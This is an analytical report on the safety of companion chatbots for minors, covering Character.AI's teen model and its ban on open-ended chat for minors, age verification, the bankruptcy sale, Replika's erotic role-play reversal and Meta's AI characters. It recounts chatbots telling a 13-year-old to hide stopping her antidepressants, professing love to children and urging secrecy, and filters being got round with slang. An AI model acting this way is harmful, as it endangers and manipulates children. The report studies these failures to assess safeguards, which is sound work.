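The total mixes grave replies with much milder ones, counting excessive praise as much as sexual role-play with someone who has said they are a child. The researchers also raised some of the sensitive subjects themselves and dropped the duller characters after 15 minutes, so an ordinary teenager might meet harmful replies less often. They didn't report how many replies the characters wrote altogether, so readers can't calculate a failure rate per turn. They also didn't run the same conversations from adult accounts, so the test doesn't show how much the teen model reduced harmful replies.

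Character.AI's teen version could fail badly even when there was clear evidence that the user was a child. A chatbot playing a *Star Wars* character advised a 13-year-old to stop taking prescribed antidepressants and explained how to hide this from her parents. Other characters professed love to children of 12 and 14 and told them to keep the relationship secret.

The published conversations also suggest which layer failed. In three of them, a filter blocked a character's attempt to begin a sexual scene but had let through the romantic approach that led up to it. After one of these blocks, the character urged the 12-year-old to move to a "private chat", although the conversation was already private. In another case, sexual role-play with a 14-year-old got past the filters. Filters that assess each reply mainly by its wording would produce roughly this pattern, because grooming can consist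 of many replies that look harmless on their own.

Filters on users' messages had a similar weakness. When the researcher used the 13-year-old's account to describe self-harm to a character based on Eeyore, the platform blocked the message and offered a helpline. When the researcher used a slang term instead, the character replied "that sounds nice". In a conversation with a character presented as a therapist, the filter stopped the researcher from repeating the child's age, so the model did not receive another indication that the user was a child.

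A character called Your Homework Helper refused to buy alcohol for a 14-year-old, saying this was against its values. Yet it called gummies, presumably containing cannabis, "relatively safe" and suggested that an adult friend could buy them. The underlying model had some resistance to such requests, but a small change of subject could get around it.

The on-screen measures did little to counter what the characters wrote. Radesky said almost every character claimed to be real despite the disclaimer. Messages designed to bring users back also worked against the hourly notice. When the researchers left a conversation, many characters sent notifications or emails asking them to return, and the group's report takes its title from these messages.

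Harmful replies sometimes appeared within minutes. No conversation lasted more than an hour, so the two-hour daily cap the company introduced that October would not have interrupted any of them unless the researchers had held several in one day. The test can't measure the effects of months of attachment because the children were fictional.

Character.AI told Mashable (*Character.AI*, 2025) that its safety team had reviewed the findings and tried to reproduce them. The team concluded that some of the conversations broke the company's rules and others did not. The company then adjusted some of its classifiers, the same layer that had let the replies through.

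Common Sense Media tested the service separately and found that switching to voice mode removed the protections for teenagers for some of its testers. The organisation doesn't establish the cause, but if the same model was writing the replies in both modes, the most likely explanation is that a filter built for text did not cover speech. Its *AI Companions Decoded* also reports that testers easily got around both the age checks and the protections for teenagers. At the time, Character.AI relied on the age that users gave, so a child could open an adult account and avoid the teen model.

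In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism also reported that a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein continued to flirt with an adult reporter after she told it she was a child, as Nolan recounts. Users had held more than 3,000 conversations with the character. Character.AI took it down along with several others, but this would not by itself have changed how the model responded to similar character descriptions.

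### From two hours a day to none

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day at first and lower that limit over the following weeks. Microsoft had taken the opposite approach, starting with a tight cap and then loosening it.

The initial two-hour daily cap was well above the average user's time on the platform, so a minor with average habits would not have noticed it. It mainly restricted the heaviest users, who may have been the most attached to their characters. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the cap cleared their conversations.

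The cap makes more sense as a way to wind the service down. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, told Nolan the ban was a "good first step", but she worried about the effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent. They had 27 days' notice, during which the limit fell. Whether that was long enough depends on how attached they were, and the company did not say how it chose the period.

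The company said it would look for minors who had given a false age by estimating users' ages, partly from the characters they chose to talk to, The Verge reported. Users could appeal by proving their age through an outside firm. About 10% of the platform's 20 million users, or roughly 2 million people, stood to lose chat, according to SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025). The number of minors was probably higher, since the company had until then taken users' word for their age.

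Minors could still read their old conversations and use them to make short audio and video stories. They could also make videos and streams with characters. The company soon added Stories, in which the user chooses how an illustrated plot develops. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes the feature as an effort to keep teenagers on the site.

Reports differ on whether minors could still create characters. The Verge reported that they could, while *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reported that they could no longer create chatbots. TIME's account of minors adding their own characters to videos fits The Verge's better. The first two reports may also be describing different things, since a character that appears in a video isn't necessarily one that a minor can talk to.

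These substitutes still use generated text and images, but users can't type freely to a character and get a reply. A story with a few choices at each step can lead to far fewer situations than open-ended chat, and the company can check many of them in advance. Anand insisted that sensitive material the filters had missed in old chats would not appear in the new stories, which assumes the company could now detect what it had missed before.

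Adults kept access to open-ended chat. Jain objected that the ban did not change the design features that create emotional dependence, which in her view affect adults too.

### The company's reasons

Character.AI explained that news reports and regulators had raised questions about the content teenagers might encounter and about how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". The ban follows mainly from the second concern, since a good enough filter would solve the problem if it were only bad content.

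Even if every reply a teenager received were acceptable by itself, the teenager might still talk to a character for hours a day, prefer it to friends, or get used to a companion that never needs an apology. A count of harmful replies, like the one ParentsTogether Action made, would not measure any of this. A reset would not prevent it either, because the teenager could form the same habits over many short conversations.

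Microsoft had blamed long sessions for confusing Bing's model and had capped them for every user. Character.AI attributed the problem to the activity and the user's age, so it barred people by age and did not change the model's weights or old conversations. Its approach implies that chatting might be bad for a 15-year-old even with a faultless model, whereas under Microsoft's diagnosis a better model could make long chats safe.

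Anand justified this as a precaution. He told TIME that the long-term effects of chatbot use "could be unhealthy" or were "not fully understood", without claiming that anyone had measured the harm. Common Sense Media says that adolescents are still forming their identities and act more impulsively than adults. These differences make caution more reasonable for minors, but they don't show that the risk ends at 18.

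Some of the evidence Anand cited points to faults in the models. He mentioned research by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree too readily with users, and OpenAI's acknowledgement that long conversations can become unpredictable. Both faults also occur in conversations with adults. If unpredictability in long conversations had been the main concern, shorter sessions with a fresh context would have been a more direct remedy, and adults would have needed it too.

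Anand told TIME that the timing of the decision had nothing to do with the lawsuits, and denied to Mashable that the decision was a response to specific safety concerns. That denial is hard to accept as it stands, because the company mentioned questions about the content teenagers might see in its announcement, and its safety team had recently confirmed that some of the test conversations broke its rules. Anand may have meant that no single incident had forced the decision, which is more plausible.

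The company was also under considerable pressure. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was questioning Character.AI and six other firms about their chatbots' effects on children. The September lawsuits had been filed six weeks earlier. California had passed a law on chatbots earlier in October, and the day before the announcement, two US senators proposed banning companion chatbots for minors. Futurism noted that the company's post mentioned regulators but none of the lawsuits.

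A company defending itself in court has an obvious reason to speak of unanswered questions about teenagers in general rather than failures in its own product. Timing can't prove that motive, since a company under pressure to take a precaution might still take it for its own sake. But the phrase "even when content controls work perfectly" lets the company justify a ban without admitting that its controls had failed. ParentsTogether Action's transcripts show that the controls were far from perfect, so there was a strong case for the ban even without the theory that open-ended chat is harmful in itself.

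Anand's plans do not fit that theory well. He told Mashable that the company would not reverse its decision because of a backlash. But he expected to bring typed conversation back for minors at some point, telling TIME this would happen "when the technology evolves enough" to make it more guarded. Better safeguards would address harmful content, but they would resolve the worry about chat with perfect controls only if they could also stop teenagers from becoming too attached.

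## Character.AI after the ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI's ban took full effect on 25 November 2025. To enforce it, the company had to distinguish minors from adults. Less than a year later it filed for bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general warned that whoever bought the platform could undo the ban.

### Sorting users by age

Character.AI first uses software to predict a user's age from their account and behaviour. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reports that nothing changes for users the software classifies as 18 or older, while those it flags as minors can dispute the result by submitting a selfie to Persona, an outside verification firm. Persona asks for an identity document only if the selfie check fails, and Character.AI said it never sees the documents.

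Character.AI moved users to the under-18 version as soon as the software flagged them, according to PiunikaWeb, so a wrongly flagged adult lost open-ended chat and then had to appeal. In mid-November, some adults were warned that they would lose chat but could not appeal, because the option to verify their age was missing from their settings, PiunikaWeb reported. A moderator referred them to a help article, which explained that the feature was being released gradually. On the day the ban took effect, the company offered verification only in the United States, and not yet to every user there.

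Age prediction can miss a minor or wrongly flag an adult. Persona calls the first error a false positive and the second a false negative, although many people would reverse the terms for a system that looks for minors. A company can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Persona gives the example of a "Challenge 30" check, in which someone must look over 30 to pass as over 21. This lets through few people under 21 but sends many people in their twenties to a further check.

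The company is also likely to hear much more about adults mistaken for minors than about the reverse, because adults who lose their chats complain, as they did in November, and minors who keep theirs have no reason to. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to how many minors the system misses.

### How many minors the checks could miss

Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, of whom at most 2 million had declared themselves minors. The company could identify those 2 million from their stated ages, but it needs age-prediction software to find minors whose accounts give an adult age. The number of these minors who keep open-ended chat is their total multiplied by the share the software misses.

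If all 2 million declared minors returned as adults and the software missed 10% of them, 200,000 minors would still have open-ended chat. Assuming that they all returned is pessimistic, since many presumably gave up or used the permitted features instead. But the estimate excludes minors who had claimed to be adults from the start, and nobody outside the company can say how many there were.

| Minors whose accounts give an adult age (illustrative) | 5% missed | 10% missed | 30% missed |
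|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 2 million | 100,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| 4 million | 200,000 | 400,000 | 1.2 million |

Appeals raise these numbers somewhat. If every flagged minor submitted a selfie and the check wrongly passed 5% of them, the overall miss rate would rise from 10% to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%.

Even a fairly accurate system could also flag more adults than minors, because adults far outnumber minors. Suppose that 18 million accounts give an adult age and 500,000 of them belong to minors. Software that missed 10% of the minors and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults would flag 450,000 minors and 875,000 adults. About two-thirds of those flagged would be adults, so a reliable appeal process matters a great deal.

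These error rates are all invented, because Character.AI does not appear to have published its own. Megan Garcia, whose son's death led to the first lawsuit, called the age verification plan "meaningless without transparency of how this will be achieved" in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

The company could have given at least a partial answer from its own records. The attorneys general wrote that it held both "declared and inferred ages", according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026). It could compare the two to count users who claimed to be adults but whom its software judged to be minors. That count would omit minors the software missed. Estimating their number would require testing the software on a sample of users whose real ages were known.

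### Reports that minors still had access

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January 2026, about six weeks after the ban took effect. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that children could still easily reach open-ended chat, and that in practice the restriction covered only users who reported being under 18. If so, the age prediction had little or no effect. But these are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and the passage making them cites no test or count. The gradual rollout makes some failures in those weeks plausible, but it doesn't show how common they were or whether they continued.

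The complaint also objects to Stories, one of the features the company offered minors in place of chat. It alleges that users under 18 could set up scenarios depicting explicit relationships and violence between characters. The company had presented such features as the safer option, so this allegation concerns minors who obeyed the ban as well as those who got around it.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, said state investigations had found weak age verification, according to UA.News' *40 US state attorneys general demand data protections from Character.AI*. Those investigations began in 2024, so some or all of the finding may describe the system before the ban. Hwb, the Welsh Government's education site, says Character.AI has no age verification, but its guide describes the ban as still in preparation, so it is probably out of date.

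No independent test since November 2025 seems to have measured how many minors still have access to open-ended chat. The ParentsTogether Action test from before the ban doesn't provide an estimate, because its researchers registered their accounts as minors and studied what the characters wrote to them.

### The young people who lost chat

Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban but warned that the weeks after it could be dangerous. Children might feel as though "their best friend just died", she said in public broadcaster KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, and such abrupt losses had been associated with at least some suicidal behaviour. She asked California's public health department to warn parents. The department did not tell KQED whether it would.

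The evidence for this risk was thin but serious. Garcia's son had become despondent when she took away his phone, and after his death she interpreted this as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. A single case can't show whether he was reacting to the loss of the character, the loss of the phone, or his other problems, but it makes it reasonable to ask for precautions without waiting for statistics.

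Character.AI's main precaution was to shrink the daily limit on chat gradually. A spokesperson, Cassie Lawrence, told KQED that the company had also consulted experts in teenagers' online safety and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media agreed that a gradual reduction was better than a sudden stop, but wanted a slower one and direct help in reaching clinicians. Neither the company nor its critics seem to have had data on how fast the limit should shrink.

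Some teenagers had used the characters for comfort or to write fiction. Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?* (2026) describes a study of 2,236 posts by users aged 13 to 17, collected between July 2024 and March 2025 from Character.AI's official Discord server, an online forum with more than 500,000 members. Of these users, 59% had created characters, and one had written a three-book saga through conversations with characters. Others used "comfort bots", such as a character from a favourite novel who offered sympathy during a menstrual period.

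The study shows what these teenagers valued before the ban. Teenagers who post on a fan server are probably more enthusiastic than most users, and more willing to describe a pleasant use than a shameful one, so the study can't establish how many depended on a character or how they coped without it.

There appear to be no good public data on whether the ban caused distress or how many of these young people moved to other chatbots. A lack of reports of a wave of crises would be weak reassurance, since a grieving teenager may not tell anyone the cause and many parents did not know about the characters. A teenager who switched to a less careful service might be worse off but would still count as a success in Character.AI's figures.

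### Settlements and bankruptcy

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by families who alleged that the chatbots had harmed their children, as IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* recounts. By October, Character.AI had preliminary settlements with five families, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. If the settlements become final, no trial in those cases will decide whether the chatbots caused the harm or whether their design made the product defective.

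The company's legal troubles continued after the settlements. Besides Kentucky's lawsuit, it faced one from Pennsylvania, which sued in May because a character had allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in the state. On 12 October the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a business keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that Colin Adams, by then the chief executive, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

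Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It cited legal expenses and the high price of computing power and AI specialists. Advertising and subscriptions brought in far less than it spent. It had also lost its founders to Google, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. By late summer, managers feared that the company would not survive because so many employees were leaving. Disney then hired 66 of the 86 who remained and let them help keep the service running during the sale.

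The ban was not among these stated causes. It may have cost the company some revenue, but losing perhaps a tenth of its users seems far too small a change to explain the losses. However, some of the company's legal expenses came from the same lawsuits that had put it under pressure to impose the ban.

Those who stayed were heavy users. CNA reported that active users averaged two hours a day in October 2026, compared with the 70 to 80 minutes TIME had reported a year earlier. The two figures may count users differently, and the average would also rise if light users left, so the difference doesn't show that adults had become more attached. Still, the ban hadn't made long sessions unusual.

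### A limit that a buyer could remove

On 14 October, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case. They considered the company's limits on minors voluntary and incomplete, and feared a buyer could bypass or reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They asked the court to require any buyer to verify users' ages effectively and restrict minors' interactions with the characters. Their lawyer, Abigail Ryan, told the judge that the states did not want past harms to "start over with a new purchaser".

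The ban was easy to reverse because the platform's software enforces it without involving the model that writes the characters' replies. The software checks whether an account belongs to a minor and, if so, does not open a chat. According to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026), the proposed sale contract covered the website and apps, the platform's software, the AI models and their weights, the characters users had created, and the users' chats. A buyer of these assets could restore open-ended chat for minors by changing a rule in the software, without retraining any model.

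Disney also agreed to pay $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology. The licence covers parts of the AI technology and safety systems but not the platform, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026). Restrictions on who may use Character.AI's website do not limit what another company builds with the same technology.

A safeguard in the weights would have been harder for a buyer to remove than a rule about age, because the buyer would have had to retrain or replace the model. But the age rule works with whatever model the platform runs. After its founders left, Character.AI stopped developing its own models and came to rely on open-source ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Any safeguard trained into the old weights would have been lost in that change.

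Training alone can't enforce a ban on minors either, because a model has no information about a user's age unless something in the context reveals it. But training can make replies safer for everyone, including minors whom the age check misses. Those minors get the adult version of the service, so the quality of the model matters most where the age limit fails.

Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, defended voluntary limits when the company announced the ban. She compared them to age ratings for films and video games, and argued that the First Amendment encourages companies to make such choices. A company can act faster than a legislature, and its own rule avoids the constitutional challenge a law might face. But unlike film ratings, Character.AI's ban depends on the survival of one company. Karandeep Anand had promised that Character.AI would not give in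 to a backlash against the ban, but within a year he no longer ran the company.

A legal duty would bind a new owner regardless of what the old owner had promised. Athrappully (2026) reported in *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* that a coalition that had grown to 42 attorneys general argued in a further filing on 20 November that the platform "cannot be transferred without the safeguards" that state law requires. Chatbot safety laws in four states, including California and New York, were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026).

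By then, much of the dispute was about user data. Character.AI still held the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors.

On 2 December, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs, a company formed less than three weeks earlier, as the winning bidder for its app and business. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the sale still needed a judge's approval, with a hearing scheduled for 7 December. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, the company said the buyer would continue to operate the platform but would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

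That concession addresses part of the attorneys general's objection, but it covers only minors' existing accounts, and the buyer would have to commit separately to keeping the ban. It also depends on the same age checks. If the company's software had misclassified a 15-year-old as an adult, that user's account and chats would presumably still go to the new owner.

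## Features withdrawn and restored at Replika and Meta

A new owner of Character.AI could let minors back into open-ended chat by changing a rule in the software. Luka, the San Francisco company that makes the companion chatbot Replika, reversed a restriction in a similar way. It removed erotic role-play in February 2023 and restored it for existing customers seven weeks later. Meta withdrew its AI characters from teenagers in January 2026 and promised an updated version, so the earlier characters' record may be of little use in predicting how their replacements will behave.

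### Complaints and an order from Italy

Replika gives each user a companion that can act as a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Basic conversation is free, but in 2023 erotic role-play required a subscription costing $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that some users complained in 2021 that their Replika companions had become sexually aggressive and continued after being told to stop. Some reviewers wrote that this happened in the free version, or after they had told the app they were underage. At the time, Luka was advertising "spicy selfies" to subscribers.

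Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder and chief executive, told Motherboard that Replika was never meant to be erotic. She said generative models had come to write 80% to 90% of the conversation, and when users started romantic relationships, the chatbot sometimes escalated them. Luka may have encouraged this by refining its model with reactions, such as "love" and "offensive", that users attached to replies. If the users who enjoyed flirting reacted most often, the training would have made flirting more likely for everyone. This is a guess, but it would explain why people who wanted a friend received sexual messages.

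On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy. Its *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cites press tests in which children received unsuitable replies, and app store reviews that complained of sexual content. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block those who later wrote that they were underage. Luka disputed part of this, claiming its mobile app already had an age gate.

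Luka itself decided to remove erotic role-play outside Italy. The order applied only in Italy, where the company blocked the whole service, and did not require it to remove the feature. Kuyda said it was difficult to make an unfiltered experience "really safe for everyone", The Decoder reported. Restricting all users also allowed Luka, which had weak age checks, to protect minors without having to identify them.

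Luka did not announce the change, according to PC Gamer. Users discovered it when their companions answered sexual messages with "let's change the subject". Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes how Travis Butterworth's companion Lily Rose, whom he had designated as his wife in the app, began rebuffing him after three years.

The removal was incomplete at first. When Motherboard tested its own Replika soon afterwards, the chatbot mostly deflected requests for sex, but the next day it suggested a make-out session. Luka may have adjusted something overnight, or the replies may have differed by chance.

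### Mourning on Reddit and in experiments

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compares posts written before and after 3 February 2023 in Replika communities on Reddit. The sample contains 12,793 posts by 3,784 users from January and February of that year. Automated classifiers labelled the tone of each post, and a word list identified mentions of mental health problems.

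| Measure | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022. The effect size for this contrast was 1.84, measured by Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. Researchers usually call 0.8 large. Daily shares vary much less than individual people do, so the figure shows a sharp change in the forum, not how badly the average user was affected.

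Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad and found explicit sadness in 65. Sixty of those linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 linked it to losing the companion entirely. The software had therefore overcounted sadness, but most of the posts it flagged were about the update. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

The comparison can't show how many users suffered. Posting quadrupled, so the people writing in February probably differed from those writing in January. The Italian order also came at almost the same time, and some of the anger may have come from users in Italy who had lost the whole app. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their research is correlational.

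In an experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined that the company had just updated their companion. Some read that it had become cold and rejected them, while others read that it had not changed. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original version. Participants then rated how much they would mourn the original companion, on a scale up to 100.

| Imagined update | No option to return | Option to return |
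|---|---|---|
| Companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |

Participants mourned a companion that had turned cold less when they had the option to return (*d* = 0.44), but still much more than they mourned an unchanged companion with the same option (*d* = 0.92). When nothing had changed, the option increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. Participants were reacting to an imagined event, and most regarded their companion as a friend, so the experiment probably understates what someone in Butterworth's position would feel.

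In a separate survey, 120 Replika users rated how much they would mourn various losses. The average rating was 64 for their companion, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Yet they did not expect to be significantly more disappointed at losing the companion than at losing a favourite app or car. The researchers take this contrast as a sign that users would feel something closer to bereavement than to annoyance with a product. They recruited through Replika's online communities, with help from Kuyda, so the sample probably overrepresents devoted users.

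The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* with a comparison to OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that both changes provoked a backlash, but Replika's users showed more sadness and more often described a total loss of the companion's persona. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises a wider analysis of 30 disruptions to AI companions, which found that expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts on Reddit increased immediately afterwards.

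A warning might have helped Replika's users. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research in which people felt less loss when they knew in advance that an immersive conversation with an AI would end, especially if they were strongly attached. Luka gave no notice, whereas Character.AI gave minors 27 days. Luka also withdrew a feature that users had paid for and its advertisements had promised.

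### The return for existing customers

On 24 March 2023 Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. She wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Tong reports in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* that Butterworth switched Lily Rose back at three the next morning and found her "instantly sexual again". Newer customers did not get the option. Luka planned a separate app for romantic relationships, with advice from psychologists.

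The cut-off date was a sensible way to help users who had lost erotic role-play, but a poor way to protect children. Everyone who qualified had joined before the Italian order, when, by the Garante's account, Luka did not check ages. A child who had subscribed in January could have regained the feature, which was unavailable to an adult who joined in March. The paywall and the app stores' age rating gave some protection. Luka also told the Garante that it was working on automated ways to spot underage users from their conversations.

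In June 2023 Luka offered Italy stricter terms, promising that a relaunched Italian service would include romantic content for paying users but no sexual content. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) nevertheless found that Luka had broken data protection law up to February 2023 and that its newer age checks still had gaps. The Garante fined Luka €5 million, according to its press release *AI*, which also announced an inquiry into how Luka had trained the model.

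### A filter, an instruction or a different model

Luka has never clearly explained how it removed erotic role-play, and the available accounts point in different directions.

Motherboard attributes the change to new filters. That fits the stock reply about changing the subject. It also fits the shifting behaviour in the first week, because a company can adjust a filter in minutes. De Freitas and colleagues note that Luka may have altered its filters several times.

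Luka's letters to the Garante describe similar filters, which detected words and phrases connected with harm and then prompted the model to respond differently, for example by changing the subject. Luka's examples were self-harm, insults and murder, not sex. If it used the same method for sex, the change was partly a filter and partly an instruction, since the filter would have had to add something to the model's context or otherwise steer its reply.

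There is also evidence that Replika switched to a different model when it removed erotic role-play. Business Insider's *An AI company brought back a feature to restore their chatbot's 'personalities'* describes the restoration as a return to "old conversation models". Shortly before the removal, Kuyda had written about technical improvements coming to Replika's model. Users complained that their companion's whole personality had gone, including some users of the free version, which was not supposed to include erotic role-play. A filter for sexual content could have caused some of this by blocking ordinary affection too, but a new model would explain it more easily.

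| Possible change in February | What switching back would do | Could the February version still produce erotic role-play? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on messages or replies | Turn the filter off | Yes, if the filter let it through |
| Instruction added to the context | Remove the instruction | Yes, without the instruction |
| New model | Load the old weights | Unknown |

The most likely explanation seems to be a combination of a filter blocking sexual content and updates Luka was making to the model at the same time. Only Luka could settle this, by running the February version without its filters and extra instructions.

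Under all three explanations, Luka still had weights that could produce erotic role-play, and customers got them back by changing a setting. Seven weeks without sexual replies had therefore removed nothing from the model that Butterworth was using again in March. If his companion was exactly as before, its tendency to push romantic conversations further had presumably returned too. This mattered less once people had to choose the old version, because those who had complained of unwanted advances could leave the setting alone. Making the old version optional reduced the number of people likely to object, but it did not improve the model's ability to recognise when a user had refused.

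### Romantic chats with minors at Meta

Meta's AI Studio, a platform on Instagram, lets people create chatbot characters and talk with those that others have made. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some characters had talked about sex with accounts registered to children. One, using the voice of the wrestler John Cena, did so with a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* recounts these findings and reports that Meta called such use so "manufactured" as to be hypothetical, but said it had taken additional measures anyway.

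Within three days of the *Journal*'s article, Instagram was blocking minors from AI Studio. 404 Media tried several accounts with birth dates under 18, and each got an error message that the page might no longer exist. Accounts registered to adults still worked. The test shows that Meta had blocked one route for minors who gave their real age, but not whether the characters had become safer or whether minors could reach them another way. Some minors presumably still had access, or later regained it, because Meta announced nine months afterwards that it would withdraw characters from teenagers.

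The sexual replies may not have been only a malfunction. The *Journal*'s sources said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pushed staff to loosen the characters' restrictions, and that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. An internal document leaked in the summer of 2025 showed that Meta's guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with minors, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. Meta then announced that its chatbots would no longer discuss sensitive topics with teenagers.

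Meta's own rules permitted at least some of the conversations that caused the outcry, whereas Microsoft had not wanted Bing to threaten anyone. Part of the remedy was therefore to change the rules, though Meta would still have had to apply the new ones through training, the system prompt or filters.

### The pause for teenagers

In January 2026 Meta announced that, in the coming weeks, teenagers would lose access to its AI characters "until the updated experience is ready". The pause covered users worldwide who had given a teenager's birth date or whom Meta's software identified as likely teenagers. The Independent's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* noted that Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles the following week over harm to children. Character.AI had barred minors from open-ended chat two months before Meta's announcement.

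Teenagers kept access to the Meta AI assistant, with what the company called age-appropriate protections. The pause's effect on them depends partly on whether the assistant and the characters run on the same model, which neither The Independent nor The Decoder reports.

If Meta's characters and its assistant share a model, the pause removed the characters' descriptions but left teenagers talking to the same model. This would help where a description made the model flirtatious. But unless the protections prevented it, a teenager could still recreate much of a character's context in one message by asking the assistant to play a boyfriend. Lu and colleagues also found that models without any assigned character drifted during emotional conversations. If Meta uses separate models, tests of the characters are little evidence that the assistant behaves well or badly. Either way, the assistant needs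 its own tests, using accounts registered to teenagers.

Meta planned to bring the characters back with tools that would let parents see and control more of how their children used AI. According to The Decoder, these tools would apply to the updated characters once they were ready. The January reports contain no details of what else Meta intended to update or when teenagers would get the characters back.

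In August 2026 Meta settled a lawsuit brought by the attorneys general of 29 states over children's addiction to social media. According to *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026), the company agreed to pay about $18 billion over ten years and to limit minors to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram. The limit lasts up to five years, but if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar rules, it drops to one hour and lasts ten years. Meta also agreed to block minors' feeds at night, restrict access during school hours and verify ages more strictly.

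Wilkins doesn't mention AI characters among the terms, so it's unclear from his account whether the settlement covers them. The two-hour daily limit might restrict them indirectly if time spent chatting inside Instagram counts towards it. Stricter age verification could matter more, because the pause only works for teenagers whom Meta identifies as teenagers.

### Testing a relaunched character

Butterworth needed only one conversation to find that Replika's erotic role-play had returned. Showing that a revised character no longer makes sexual advances to teenagers takes far more, because a few clean conversations may be luck. Suppose testers hold *n* independent conversations and see no failure. The highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

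(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, *p* is about 3/*n*. Ten clean conversations are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, 300 with about 1%, and 3,000 with about 0.1%. If a million teenage users each had one conversation, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean a thousand failures.

The calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble those of real teenagers, which is hard to arrange. A tester who chats for 15 minutes will not reproduce a relationship of several months, and one who opens with a sexual question may miss a character that starts with flattery. The results would also apply only to the version tested, so testers would have to start again if Meta changed the model or the system prompt.

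Even if a character behaved well, outside testers couldn't tell whether Meta had retrained the model or was filtering out the same replies as before. Meta could settle this by giving the old and new versions the same test messages, with and without filters, and publishing how often each one failed.

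## Break reminders in ChatGPT and conversation endings in Claude

Meta and Character.AI each blocked teenagers from a feature, but OpenAI kept ChatGPT's open-ended chat available to both teenagers and adults. It did so even after acknowledging in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI added break reminders, extra limits for teenagers and further training, but no general turn cap as a safety measure. Also in August 2025, Anthropic let two of its Claude models end conversations, mainly out of concern for the models themselves.

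### OpenAI's account of long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI. After the *New York Times* reported on the lawsuit, the company published a statement on how ChatGPT handles people in crisis (Edwards, 2025, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*). The statement did not name the Raines and referred only to "recent heartbreaking cases".

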